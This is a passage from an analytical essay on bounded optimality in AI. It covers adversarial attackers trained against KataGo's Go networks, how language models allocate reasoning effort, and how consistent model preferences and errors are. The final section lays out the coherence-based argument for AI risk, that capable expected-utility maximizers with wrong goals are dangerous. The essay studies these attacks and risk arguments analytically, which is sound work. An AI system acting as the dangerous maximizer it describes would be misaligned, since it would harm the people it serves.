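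A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* suspected that convolution was the problem, and compared retraining to squeezing a balloon, which only moves the bulge. The nine rounds of retraining are evidence against the balloon comparison, because each new network could still beat all the earlier attackers after learning a new defense. However, the games against earlier attackers were still in the training data, and nine kinds of attack may be too few to use up the network's capacity.

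The transformer's failure also makes convolution an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues found an 11×11 position, won for Black, where the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning after 512 visits. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%. If the network had too few layers to follow a large ring, it would probably do better on such a small board. The researchers now suspect self-play, because an opponent that evaluates positions the same way may never expose the mistake. KataGo's developer agrees that the data are the problem. He argues that rings are rare in self-play and come in so many varieties that what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over.

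The network's architecture may still matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network and a mixture of convolutional and transformer layers on the same million human games. On 24 recorded games by Wang and colleagues' attacker, the mixed network reduced what they call the attack probability from 70% to 24%. With the same thinking time, it also won 61% of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 54% for the convolutional one. On the chip reading, it is a better program on both counts. But no one trained a new attacker against it in this experiment, and the defenses above also looked good until someone trained new attackers against them.

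The best evidence on KataGo's defenses is out of date because the KataGo project released a large new network in April 2026. The new network has 40 blocks of layers, compared with 18 in the May 2024 network. It is an open question whether a newly trained attacker could beat it.

It may also be possible to defend these networks by training them on many more attacks. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, so reducing the computation needed to train attackers would allow the defenders to train on many more attacks.

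### Exploitable but optimal

An agent's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent would score against it than if both sides played perfectly. Any particular attacker's gain over the perfect-play score is a lower bound on exploitability. Unlike bounded optimality, exploitability is defined without reference to the agent's machine or the opponents it is likely to meet.

Rock-paper-scissors shows that a program can be optimal in its task environment and still be easy to exploit. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and opponents play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A program that always plays paper averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, the best possible score in this task environment. It is also as exploitable as a program can be, since an opponent who always plays scissors beats it every time. A program that picks each move with equal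 probability can't be exploited, but it averages only 0. We can infer one property from the other only if we know how often each kind of opponent will appear.

The task environment is harder to specify when attackers train against a particular program, because the opponents then depend on the program. The mail sorter had a similar problem when customers changed their handwriting in response to its mistakes. A designer can specify the attackers' resources instead of their strategy. For example, the task environment might include an attacker who has a copy of the program and 300 GPU-days to train against it. Each program then has a definite average score against attackers trained to beat it, and the best program is the one with the highest score.

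Measuring that score is difficult, because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was badly trained. Tseng and colleagues used 1,098 GPU-days to adapt an existing attacker to KataGo's networks of late 2023, and the adapted attacker won 27% of games against the December network at 65,536 visits. They later used 293 GPU-days to adapt the same attacker to the May 2024 network. This version won 35% of games against the December network, although it had never trained against that network.

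## Language models that decide how long to reason

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Its weights largely determine how long it reasons, whereas KataGo's users set the number of visits for each move. The model writes one token at a time, and writing 2,000 tokens takes at least 20 times as much computation as writing 100. The reasoning ends when the model produces a closing marker, so any training that changes the weights can also change how long the model reasons on each question.

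The developer usually limits how long a model can reason. If we treat the machine as the network's architecture plus that limit, then when the model stops reasoning is part of the program. Judging the model by bounded optimality therefore includes checking whether other weights would have made it stop at better points.

### The value of computation

A further step of reasoning is worth taking if it should improve the answer by more than it costs. Russell and Wefald made this exact in 1991 with the value of computation, which De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write as

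$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[U(a')\mid b']-\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]\Big]-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

Here *b* is what the agent believes now, *b′* is what it will believe after computation *c*, and *U(a)* is the utility of giving answer *a*. The bracket compares the best answer after computing with the best answer before. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives stopping a value of zero, so the agent should stop when no computation has a positive value.

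By this measure, a computation that cannot change the answer is worthless. Suppose a model gives option A a 60% chance of being right and option B 40%. One possible check would move A's chance to 70% or 50%, with equal probability. Switching to B would not improve accuracy in either case, so the model's expected accuracy stays at 60% and the check only uses up compute. Another check would move A's chance to 90% or 30%, again with equal probability. At 30%, the model would switch to B and be right 70% of the time. Its expected accuracy therefore rises to 80%, and the check is worth 0.2 minus a penalty for the compute it uses.

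The rule can go badly wrong when applied to one step at a time. One example is the transformer that finds the parity of a string by writing down the running parity after each bit. With ten random bits, it still has only a 50% chance of being right after nine steps. Each of those steps seems to have a negative value, so a model that looked only one step ahead would guess immediately, although all ten steps together raise its accuracy to 100%. The value of a step therefore has to include the later steps it makes possible, a point that Oh and Gobet draw from research on human planning.

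A bounded-optimal model only has to stop reasoning at the point a good calculation would have given, while metalevel rationality would require it to pick the best computation every time.

### Where the best stopping point moves

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time after 10 steps of reasoning, 80% after 30 and 86% after 100. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

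| Steps | Accuracy | Net value at 0.0005 per step | Net value at 0.002 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.595 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 80% | 0.785 | **0.74** |
| 100 | 86% | **0.81** | 0.66 |

The model should take 100 steps at the lower penalty per step and stop after 30 at the higher one. The last 70 steps add 0.06, or about 0.00086 each, so stopping after 30 becomes better once the penalty per step exceeds that figure. At the lower penalty, a model that always takes 100 steps has no training gap from stopping if 30 and 100 steps are the only choices. At the higher penalty, its gap is at least 0.08.

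The best reasoning length also depends on the question. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best length ranged from about 1,000 tokens at the easiest level to 7,500 at the hardest. No single fixed length would suit all of these problems.

### Does economy emerge by itself?

Developers have usually trained reasoning models to get answers right, without rewarding brevity. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) claim in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that resource rationality emerges anyway.

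Hu and colleagues generated 3,000 problems and gave them to four language models. Each problem shows several trials, with the variables that were on or off in each trial and the resulting output. Two of the variables determine the output through a logical function such as AND, and the model has to find the pair. The problems used ten functions and had from 3 to 16 variables. Two of the models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Next Thinking, are reasoning models. The other two, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Next Instruct, learned from examples to follow instructions and can write out steps when asked.

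A model can solve the problem by testing each pair in turn against the trials, or by going through the trials and eliminating the pairs that each one rules out. Testing needs little memory because the model considers one pair at a time, while elimination requires it to keep track of every pair still possible. The models mostly used testing with 3 variables, which form only 3 pairs, and shifted towards elimination as the number of variables grew (16 variables form 120 pairs).

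The shift was weaker for XOR, where the output is on if exactly one of the two variables is on, and for its opposite, XNOR. The Qwen models almost never used elimination on these functions. Hu and colleagues explain that a single trial rules out less under XOR, so elimination isn't worth the memory it takes.

This explanation needs some correction, because an XOR trial can rule out more pairs than an AND trial. Suppose 8 of the 16 variables are on in a trial. Under AND, an "on" output leaves 28 of the 120 pairs and an "off" output leaves 92. Under XOR, the two outputs leave 64 and 56. If every pair is equally likely at the start, the average number left is 77 under AND and 60 under XOR. AND does make it easier to keep track of the remaining pairs, because an "on" output lets the model cross out whole variables instead of a scattered set of pairs. The models may have been avoiding the harder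 tracking under XOR, but nobody measured how much computation it took.

The statistical evidence for the shift is modest. A regression on the number of pairs, the number of trials and their interaction had a pseudo *R*² of 0.16, and the number of pairs alone gave 0.147. Pseudo *R*² tends to be lower than ordinary *R*², but these values still leave most of the variation in strategy unexplained. Another language model, Kimi K2, labeled the strategies and agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 test cases. That is accurate enough to detect a broad trend, but random mislabeling would weaken the fit, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger.

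A bigger problem is that Hu and colleagues never calculated the best strategy for any of these problems. Testing pairs and elimination have the same worst-case running time, so it isn't obvious which takes less computation. When the models returned to testing pairs as the number of trials grew, the researchers inferred that elimination was no longer worth the computation it required. But their only evidence of how much it required was the models' choices, as in Howes and colleagues' explanation of hurried choices. A better test would be to make each model use both methods on the same problems, record the accuracy and the length of its reasoning with each, and check whether it had chosen the better method when free to choose.

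The shift also has a simpler explanation. A model that checks 120 pairs one by one has many chances to slip, so a model trained only for accuracy could learn to eliminate pairs even if it had no tendency to save effort. Reasoning clearly helped, since DeepSeek R1 was almost always right, while accuracy quickly approached chance or zero when a model had to answer directly. R1 also wrote more when there were more variables or trials, but this doesn't show that it wrote no more than it needed. Hu and colleagues mention that longer reasoning might reflect trouble keeping track of information through attention rather than deliberate allocation of effort.

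### Long reasoning about easy questions

A model that has learned to economize should reason briefly about trivial questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim et al., 2025) tests this with questions so simple that another model answered each one correctly in all eight attempts. One question asks for the length in centimeters of a one-meter steel rod. Most of the reasoning models in the study used more than 1,300 reasoning tokens per question.

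Qwen3-8B can run with its reasoning on or off, so the benefit of reasoning can be compared with its cost. It got 95.9% of the simple questions right without reasoning and 98.1% with reasoning, which used an average of 1,588 tokens. If a right answer is worth a dollar, reasoning is worthwhile when tokens cost less than about $14 per million. If a right answer is worth one cent, which seems generous for a unit conversion, the limit falls to about 14 cents per million, and counting the user's wait would lower it further.

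Other results are hard to defend under any penalty on reasoning tokens, however small. When Aggarwal and colleagues added an instruction not to overthink, the Qwen3 models used 23% fewer tokens on the simple questions and were right just as often. Weights that behaved this way without the instruction would be a better program for those questions. Adding irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions lengthened the reasoning by about 42 tokens per option, which suggests that the length of the reasoning depends partly on superficial features of the question.

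*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which only adds length, from harmful overthinking, in which a model reaches the right answer and then loses it. Verbose overthinking is a fault only if the utility function penalizes tokens. If it counts only right answers, a model that uses ten times as many tokens to reach the same answer scores just as well, so the extra length creates no training gap. Harmful overthinking lowers the score even when there is no penalty for tokens.

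*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly released models on 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. Each model reasoned about each question 16 times. The researchers cut off each piece of reasoning about every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut, so they could see how accuracy changed as the same line of reasoning grew longer. Comparing long and short answers would have been misleading, because models tend to write more about harder questions.

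On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first reached its measured peak, and final accuracy was 9.03 percentage points below that peak. Most of the later steps made no measurable difference.

These figures exaggerate the waste, because the researchers found each peak in hindsight. If a model's true accuracy stays at 50% throughout its reasoning, and someone measures it at 30 places with 16 answers each, luck alone will make the highest of the 30 results about 75% on average. The model would then appear to have lost 25 percentage points by continuing to reason. When Guan and colleagues used only 4 answers at each place, the apparent waste was 74.7% of tokens and the apparent loss was 11.1 percentage points. Both fell steadily as they used more answers, and would probably keep falling beyond 16.

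The hindsight problem also affects Guan and colleagues' estimates of what better stopping could achieve. With the best token limit for each question, the models would match their normal accuracy using about 35% of the tokens, and with the best stopping point for each separate piece of reasoning, they would need about 14%. No model could follow such a rule, because finding those points requires knowing which answers are right. The estimates are upper bounds on what stopping earlier could gain on this particular reasoning, but not on the whole training gap, since better weights might produce different reasoning. The three practical stopping methods tested all fell short of these estimates.

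### Giving up too soon

Models can also reason too little, which is easiest to see when their reasoning is turned off. On tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues chose because reasoning helps with them, Qwen3-14B got 14% right without reasoning and 52.4% with it. In some mazes, models without reasoning wrote that they were running a systematic search but took the first plausible path.

A model can also write a great deal without following any idea far enough, which Yue Wang and colleagues called underthinking in 2025. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites their finding that on difficult problems, models used 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. A model that keeps abandoning promising approaches after a few steps uses its tokens on solutions it never finishes. However, the comparison doesn't prove that switching causes mistakes,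 since a model with no workable idea will both switch often and get the answer wrong.

According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models tend to reason too long about simple problems and too little about complex ones. Such a model could do better with the same total number of tokens by using fewer on simple problems and more on complex ones. If the total number of tokens was limited, this poor allocation would be a training gap even if the developer cared only about accuracy.

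### Judging new games

A question's difficulty doesn't reliably indicate how much a model should reason about it. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the rules of 121 board games, most of them newly invented variants of tic-tac-toe, and asked the models to estimate how each game would turn out and how much fun it would be. The researchers then compared the number of reasoning tokens used by five models, including o3, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1.

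The number of tokens a model used had no measurable link to how many features of a game differed from tic-tac-toe. It also wasn't strongly related to how close the model's estimate came to the result of perfect play. The models usually used far fewer tokens on the question about fun, although it is vaguer and may involve several smaller questions.

Collins and colleagues conclude that models need to adapt their effort better. They may be right, but an unfamiliar game can still be easy to judge. If three in a row wins on a large board, for example, the first player's advantage is obvious. Reasoning only briefly about the question of fun could also be sensible, if more reasoning wouldn't bring the model closer to what people enjoy. The value of computation depends on how much it would improve the answer, and finding that out would require measuring accuracy at several reasoning lengths for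 each game. The experiment shows that effort varied a lot for reasons nobody has identified, which is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' claim that models learn to avoid unnecessary reasoning without being trained to.

### Training with a price on tokens

A developer who wants a model to economize can include the cost in its training. De Sabbata and colleagues did this in 2024 with the reward

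$$R=\log \pi(y\mid z,x)-\log \pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\,\ell(z)$$

where *x* is the question, *y* the right answer, *z* the written reasoning and ℓ(*z*) its length in tokens. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning increases the probability that the model gives the right answer, and γ is the price per token. If the reasoning raises that probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or 1.39. At a price of 0.01 per token, reasoning of 50 tokens earns 0.89, and reasoning of 120 tokens that works equally well earns 0.19.

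For each question, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning. The researchers kept those with above-average rewards, trained the model on them and repeated the process for five rounds. They compared this with STaR, an older method that trains on reasoning that leads to right answers, whatever its length. With a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, their method raised the average score from 47.4 to 50.1 and cut the reasoning from 223 tokens to 171. With 8 billion parameters, the score rose from 61.9 to 63.5 and the length fell from 215 tokens to 146. The reductions in length exceed the margin of error, but the differences in score fall within it.

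If adding a penalty per token shortens the reasoning without reducing accuracy, the earlier weights were not bounded-optimal under that penalty, and their training gap was at least the total penalty on the tokens saved. This applies to both STaR networks on these four kinds of question. The result is less clear for the larger network on unfamiliar exam questions, where its reasoning was 28% shorter with the new method but its score was 36.4 instead of 40.2. That drop could be chance. If it is real, the new weights are better only when the penalty per token is large enough.

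The smaller network also learned to vary the length of its reasoning. It used 72 tokens on questions that the untrained network could answer directly and 145 on the others, compared with 128 and 195 under STaR. A version of the same network trained to follow instructions used 221 and 222.

Because the reward uses logarithms, raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. A designer who wants more right answers would value the second improvement 50 times as highly, so the policy that maximizes this reward may not be the best one for the designer.

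Later methods add a length term to the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Aggarwal and colleagues tested two of them, AdaptThink and L1, on both simple and hard questions:

| | Simple: accuracy | Simple: tokens | Hard: accuracy | Hard: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.5% | 1,172 | 23.6% | 11,763 |
| With AdaptThink | 90.8% | 211 | 25.4% | 10,224 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.1% | 1,588 | 47.7% | 13,858 |
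| With L1 | 97.5% | 867 | 34.6% | 4,867 |

If half the questions are simple and half are hard, AdaptThink raises accuracy by about half a point and uses 1,250 fewer tokens per question. The accuracy gain is small enough to be chance, but the token savings show that the original weights had a training gap under any penalty per token large enough to matter.

L1 shows that a shorter policy isn't always a better one. On the hard questions, Qwen3-8B lost 13.1 points of accuracy and used about 9,000 fewer tokens. If a right answer is worth a dollar, that is an improvement only when a thousand tokens cost more than about 1.5 cents. At lower prices, the original weights are the better program for those questions, so L1's lower token use alone doesn't make them wasteful.

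Developers can also leave the weights alone and add a separate rule for stopping. *Re-FORC* (2025) uses a rule that selects whether to continue reasoning, answer, or hand the question to another model, aiming for the highest expected reward minus a penalty for compute. If the machine is taken to be the chip, the rule and both models are parts of one program.

### Learning what to forget

Reasoning takes up memory as well as time. A transformer stores numbers for every earlier token so that later tokens can refer to them, and this store, called the key-value cache, grows with every step. In *Neural Garbage Collection*, Li, Ibn Hamid and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide which parts of the cache to discard.

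At regular intervals, the model pauses generation and scores each block of the cache by how much attention it receives from the latest tokens. It then randomly selects blocks to keep, favoring those with higher scores, and permanently deletes the rest. Suppose it deletes half the cache after every 500 new tokens. Just before each deletion, the cache holds 500 tokens, then 750, then 875, and it never exceeds 1,000 however long the reasoning continues.

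The model received a reward only for right answers. Li and colleagues limited the resource, whereas De Sabbata and colleagues penalized its use. The limit is therefore part of the machine instead of the utility function. This is closer to Russell and Subramanian's original definition, where the chess computer has 8 megabytes of memory and gains nothing by leaving some unused. *Free()* (2026) describes a related method, in which an added module learns to remove redundant steps as the model reasons.

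Li and colleagues tested their model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With the peak size of the cache reduced by a factor of 2.4, the model solved 49.6% of the puzzles, compared with 21.2% for the next-best method of choosing what to delete. If the program includes the deletion rule, the next-best method had a training gap of at least 28 points under this memory limit. Some of the difference may come from learning to reason in a way that survives deletions, rather than from better choices about what to delete, but either would improve the program.

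A model with a limited cache has to lose some of its earlier work, so bounded optimality allows for some forgetting. But if the model loses a number it needs two steps later while keeping a failed attempt, that is a training fault if different weights would have kept the number.

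## How consistent language models are as they grow

A language model usually picks each token at random, using probabilities its network computes, so two runs on the same question can end in different answers. Two research groups have tested whether models become more consistent as they become more capable. One found that models' stated preferences become more orderly. The other found that models' errors did not reliably become more consistent, and that errors varied most on questions that took long reasoning.

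### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." They showed each model two events at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. Since 500 events form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some pairs, mostly those that seemed close in value.

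They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each event *x* an average utility μ<sub>x</sub> and a variance σ<sub>x</sub>². It treats every comparison as a fresh draw of both utilities from normal distributions, with the higher draw winning. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is therefore

$$\Pr(x\text{ chosen over }y)=\Phi\big((\mu_x-\mu_y)/s\big),\qquad s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Suppose three events have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The first should beat the second 84% of the time, the second should beat the third 84% of the time, and the first should beat the third 98% of the time. If a language model usually chose the third over the first, no set of averages could fit all three results.

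Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities by checking how often they predicted the model's usual choice on held-out pairs. Accuracy rose with model size. The researchers also estimated the probability that a model's preferences among three sampled events formed a cycle. Random choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time, but in the largest models the probability was below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its outcomes.

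*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models and four sets of outcomes, on religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and set. Size made little difference, as Qwen3.5-9B averaged 93.6% and the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 93.4%. But the paper describes a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior, so a good fit doesn't show that a model will act on its stated preferences.

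Questionnaires give similar results. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a wide range of tests from psychology, economics and game theory, and report higher rationality in larger models. Some of these tests rely on the model's description of itself, such as how much it enjoys thinking, which may not reflect how well it thinks.

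### What the fit leaves out

When a model has no strong preference between two events, it often chooses by position. In such cases, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever event came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B." Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, which turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and they interpret the split as indifference. Their finding that averaging made the utilities much better at predicting other choices supports this interpretation. But users normally ask a question in only one order, so the fitted preferences are more consistent than the answers users get.

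The fit also leaves out time. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and some other sum later, and found that GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve. On such a curve, a dollar in *n* months might be worth 1/(1 + 0.1*n*) dollars now. An agent with this curve prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 in two months, which is worth only $958 to it now. If both payments are moved two years further away, they are worth $294 and $319 now, so it prefers the $1,150. If it still uses the same curve two years later, it will switch to the $1,000. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better, so in this experiment larger models were closer to a pattern that would make choices inconsistent over time. The experiment didn't test for reversals, because one of the options was always immediate.

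Critics have concentrated on whether models' preferences stay consistent when questions are reworded. Mazeika and colleagues had tested this, mostly on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, by translating the questions, changing their punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and placing long software logs before them. The utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes these variations as changes of form, and argues that the context in which a model is deployed does reshape its preferences. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) objects that most evaluations use a single phrasing, and reports that sampling more phrasings revealed "crucial inconsistencies" in models' moral preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026) raised the problem for systems in which a model reads a person's description of what they want and then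 puts a dollar value on each item.

Both sides could be right, because a model's ranking can stay the same when punctuation changes and still differ between a coding job and a medical one. A preference that changes with context isn't always incoherent, since the context may contain relevant information, as the decoys in the gambling experiments did. To show incoherence, a critic needs two versions of a question that differ only in ways that shouldn't affect the model's preference.

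### Splitting errors into two parts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied tasks with right answers. They ran the same model on each task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much individual results spread around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance as a share of the total error.

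Suppose a coding agent's work has to pass two tests, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. If the agent passes a test with probability *p*, the error on that test is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over the two tests gives:

| | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | always | never | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
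| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Agent C | 90% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Agents A and B pass equally many tests, but A always fails the same one. Agent C performs best and its results vary less than B's, but it has the highest error-incoherence because it has almost no bias left. On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. The measure describes the errors that remain but doesn't show how many there are.

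Hägele and colleagues used this formula for SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. They used a version based on probabilities for two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (hard science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge). They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all available in the summer of 2025.

### Length, difficulty and size

In the clearest result, Hägele and colleagues found higher error-incoherence on questions that the models reasoned about for longer, across all the tasks and models. Those questions were also harder. To separate the two effects, the researchers divided the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the errors varied substantially more in the longer runs.

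Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. The share of their error due to variance, called error-incoherence, fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, although the researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. Gemma 3 showed similar results on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

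In a separate experiment, small transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the transformers grew, bias fell faster than variance. But these transformers produced their outputs without randomness, so the variance came from their different starting points, not from different answers to the same question.

Letting models reason for longer raised accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging the probabilities from several runs reduced it much more. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging *n* runs, for *n* up to 32, divided the variance by about *n* and did not change the bias.

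### Replies to the paper

RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it was almost always right, while a broken model that always gave the same output would count as coherent. He also thought the paper overstated the effect of size, since Gemma 3's errors became less varied as the model grew on four of the five groups of questions.

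The first objection is correct, and it matters because, as Agent C shows, a model can score as more incoherent simply by removing its systematic errors first. One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. Sohl-Dickstein, another author, defended the paper and called the link with task length extremely robust. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

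This objection is weaker against the result for reasoning length. Accuracy was lower on the questions with longer reasoning, so removing systematic errors doesn't explain why the varying share was higher there. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the pattern might come from the questions instead of the models, because a long argument can make more of the wrong options look plausible than a short one can. In the experiment with longer reasoning limits, most models became slightly more consistent, which is some evidence that length itself isn't the cause.

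*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the varying errors have several causes. An agent may lose track of something it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have the information and still choose badly. The post proposes repeating the missing information just before the decision to see whether the error disappears, but reports no results. The cause matters for bounded optimality because limited memory can excuse some forgetting, while a serious mistake that the agent could have avoided by asking one quick question is harder to excuse.

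### The same answers, scored both ways

The two lines of work are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues measured stated preferences, which have no right answer, and averaged out most of the variation between runs. Hägele and colleagues measured that variation on tasks with right answers.

The same set of answers can look consistent on one measure and inconsistent on the other. Suppose a language model chooses *x* over *y* 70% of the time, *y* over *z* 70% of the time, and *x* over *z* 85% of the time. A Thurstonian model with equally spaced utilities fits these figures almost perfectly, and the more frequent choices contain no cycle. If these were test questions and the more frequent choice was right each time, the average error would be 0.25, of which 0.1825 is variance, so error-incoherence would be 73%.

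Consistency on average doesn't fully protect such a model from a money pump, either. Suppose the model holds either *x* or *y*, and a trader keeps offering to swap it for the other for a cent, which is too little to affect the choice. The model accepts 70% of the time when it holds *y* and 30% of the time when it holds *x*. In the long run it pays a cent on 42% of the offers, although it has no cyclic preferences.

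### When is inconsistency worth its price?

A consistent ranking can save memory, because storing one value for each of 500 events takes far less space than storing a separate answer for each of 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues found signs that networks store something like one value per event. A simple formula could estimate an event's utility from a network's internal numbers for that event alone, and it worked better in larger models. For preferences of this kind, the best program for a limited machine may well be a coherent one.

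Varying errors are different, because averaging them away takes computation. Suppose one run has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16. Averaging *n* runs gives an error of 0.04 + 0.16/*n*, but uses *n* times as much computation. The table adds a penalty for each run, and the lowest total in each column is in bold:

| Runs averaged | Error | Total loss at 0.01 per run | Total loss at 0.1 per run |
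|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | **0.30** |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.08 | **0.12** | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 1.65 |

At the higher penalty, the best of these policies answers once, and 80% of its error is variance. If no other program for the machine did better, bounded optimality would permit this inconsistency. At the lower penalty, answering once has a training gap of at least 0.09 if the averaging rule counts as part of the program.

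A developer could easily make a language model consistent by fixing the random numbers it uses, so that it always gives the same answer to the same question. All the variance in its errors would become bias, but its average score over many questions would stay about the same. A high share of error from variance is therefore a fault only if another policy would score better with the same computation.

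Majority voting can also make the final choice worse. If a model picks the right one of two answers 40% of the time, a majority vote of three runs is right only 35% of the time. The same vote raises accuracy from 60% to 65%.

Testing whether limited computation justifies a model's inconsistency would require comparing policies at equal total computation. Suppose the model can write 8,000 tokens per question. The candidates might include one run of 8,000 tokens, eight runs of 1,000 tokens with their answers averaged, and a network half the size that writes twice as many tokens. They should also include weights trained specifically for short runs, since a model used to long reasoning may do badly when cut off early. The tester would fix the questions and scoring in advance, then record each policy's score and how much of its error varies between runs. If a more consistent policy scored higher,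 the original policy would have a training gap. If the single long run scored highest, that would be some evidence that its inconsistency is justified, although an untested program might still beat it.

Neither Hägele and colleagues nor the critics above ran this test. Hägele and colleagues report separately the effects of longer reasoning and of averaging, without matching the total computation used for each. They cite Snell and colleagues, who found that using computation well when answering can improve performance more than adding parameters does. A test of inconsistency would also have to measure how the errors vary.

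One of the paper's results suggests that some of the inconsistency is not justified under bounded optimality. If the shorter half of the runs is about as accurate as the longer half, and its errors vary less, a model that always reasoned briefly might be just as accurate and save enough tokens to do a second run and average the two. But the short runs may be short because the model happened to find a good approach early, and stopping the other runs at the same point wouldn't help it find one.

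Hägele and colleagues note that averaging may be impractical when actions are irreversible. An agent can't delete a file several times and average the results, for example. It can still repeat its reasoning before it acts, so a fair test on such tasks would also include policies that do this only before the actions that are hardest to undo.

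## Does the standard weaken the argument from coherence to risk?

A well-known argument for AI risk predicts that inconsistencies like those of present language models will disappear as AI becomes more capable, and that this will make AI more dangerous. It has four steps:

1. An agent with inconsistent preferences or beliefs can lose things it values and get nothing in return, as the customer who kept swapping tea, coffee and cocoa lost money.
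2. Capable agents will stop losing value this way, either because their developers select the agents that lose least or because the agents change themselves.
3. Capable agents will therefore act as expected-utility maximizers.
4. A capable maximizer of the wrong utility function is dangerous.

The original version comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that self-improving systems will turn their goals into utility functions and try to act as economists say a rational agent should, which covers steps 1 to 3. He also argued for step 4, saying that even a system with harmless goals could behave harmfully unless its designers took great care. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess program whose owner also wants it to play checkers. The program has to weigh one game against the other, and a utility function lets it do so by giving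 every outcome a number.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, developed step 2. He argued that evolution, or training that rewards results, tends to remove any habit that wastes money or time if a better habit takes little computation, even if the agent doesn't recognize its own behavior as irrational. His conclusion is more cautious than step 3. He held that people should not expect to predict specific inconsistencies in a highly optimized agent, which leaves open whether it has any.

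### Objections that do not depend on computation

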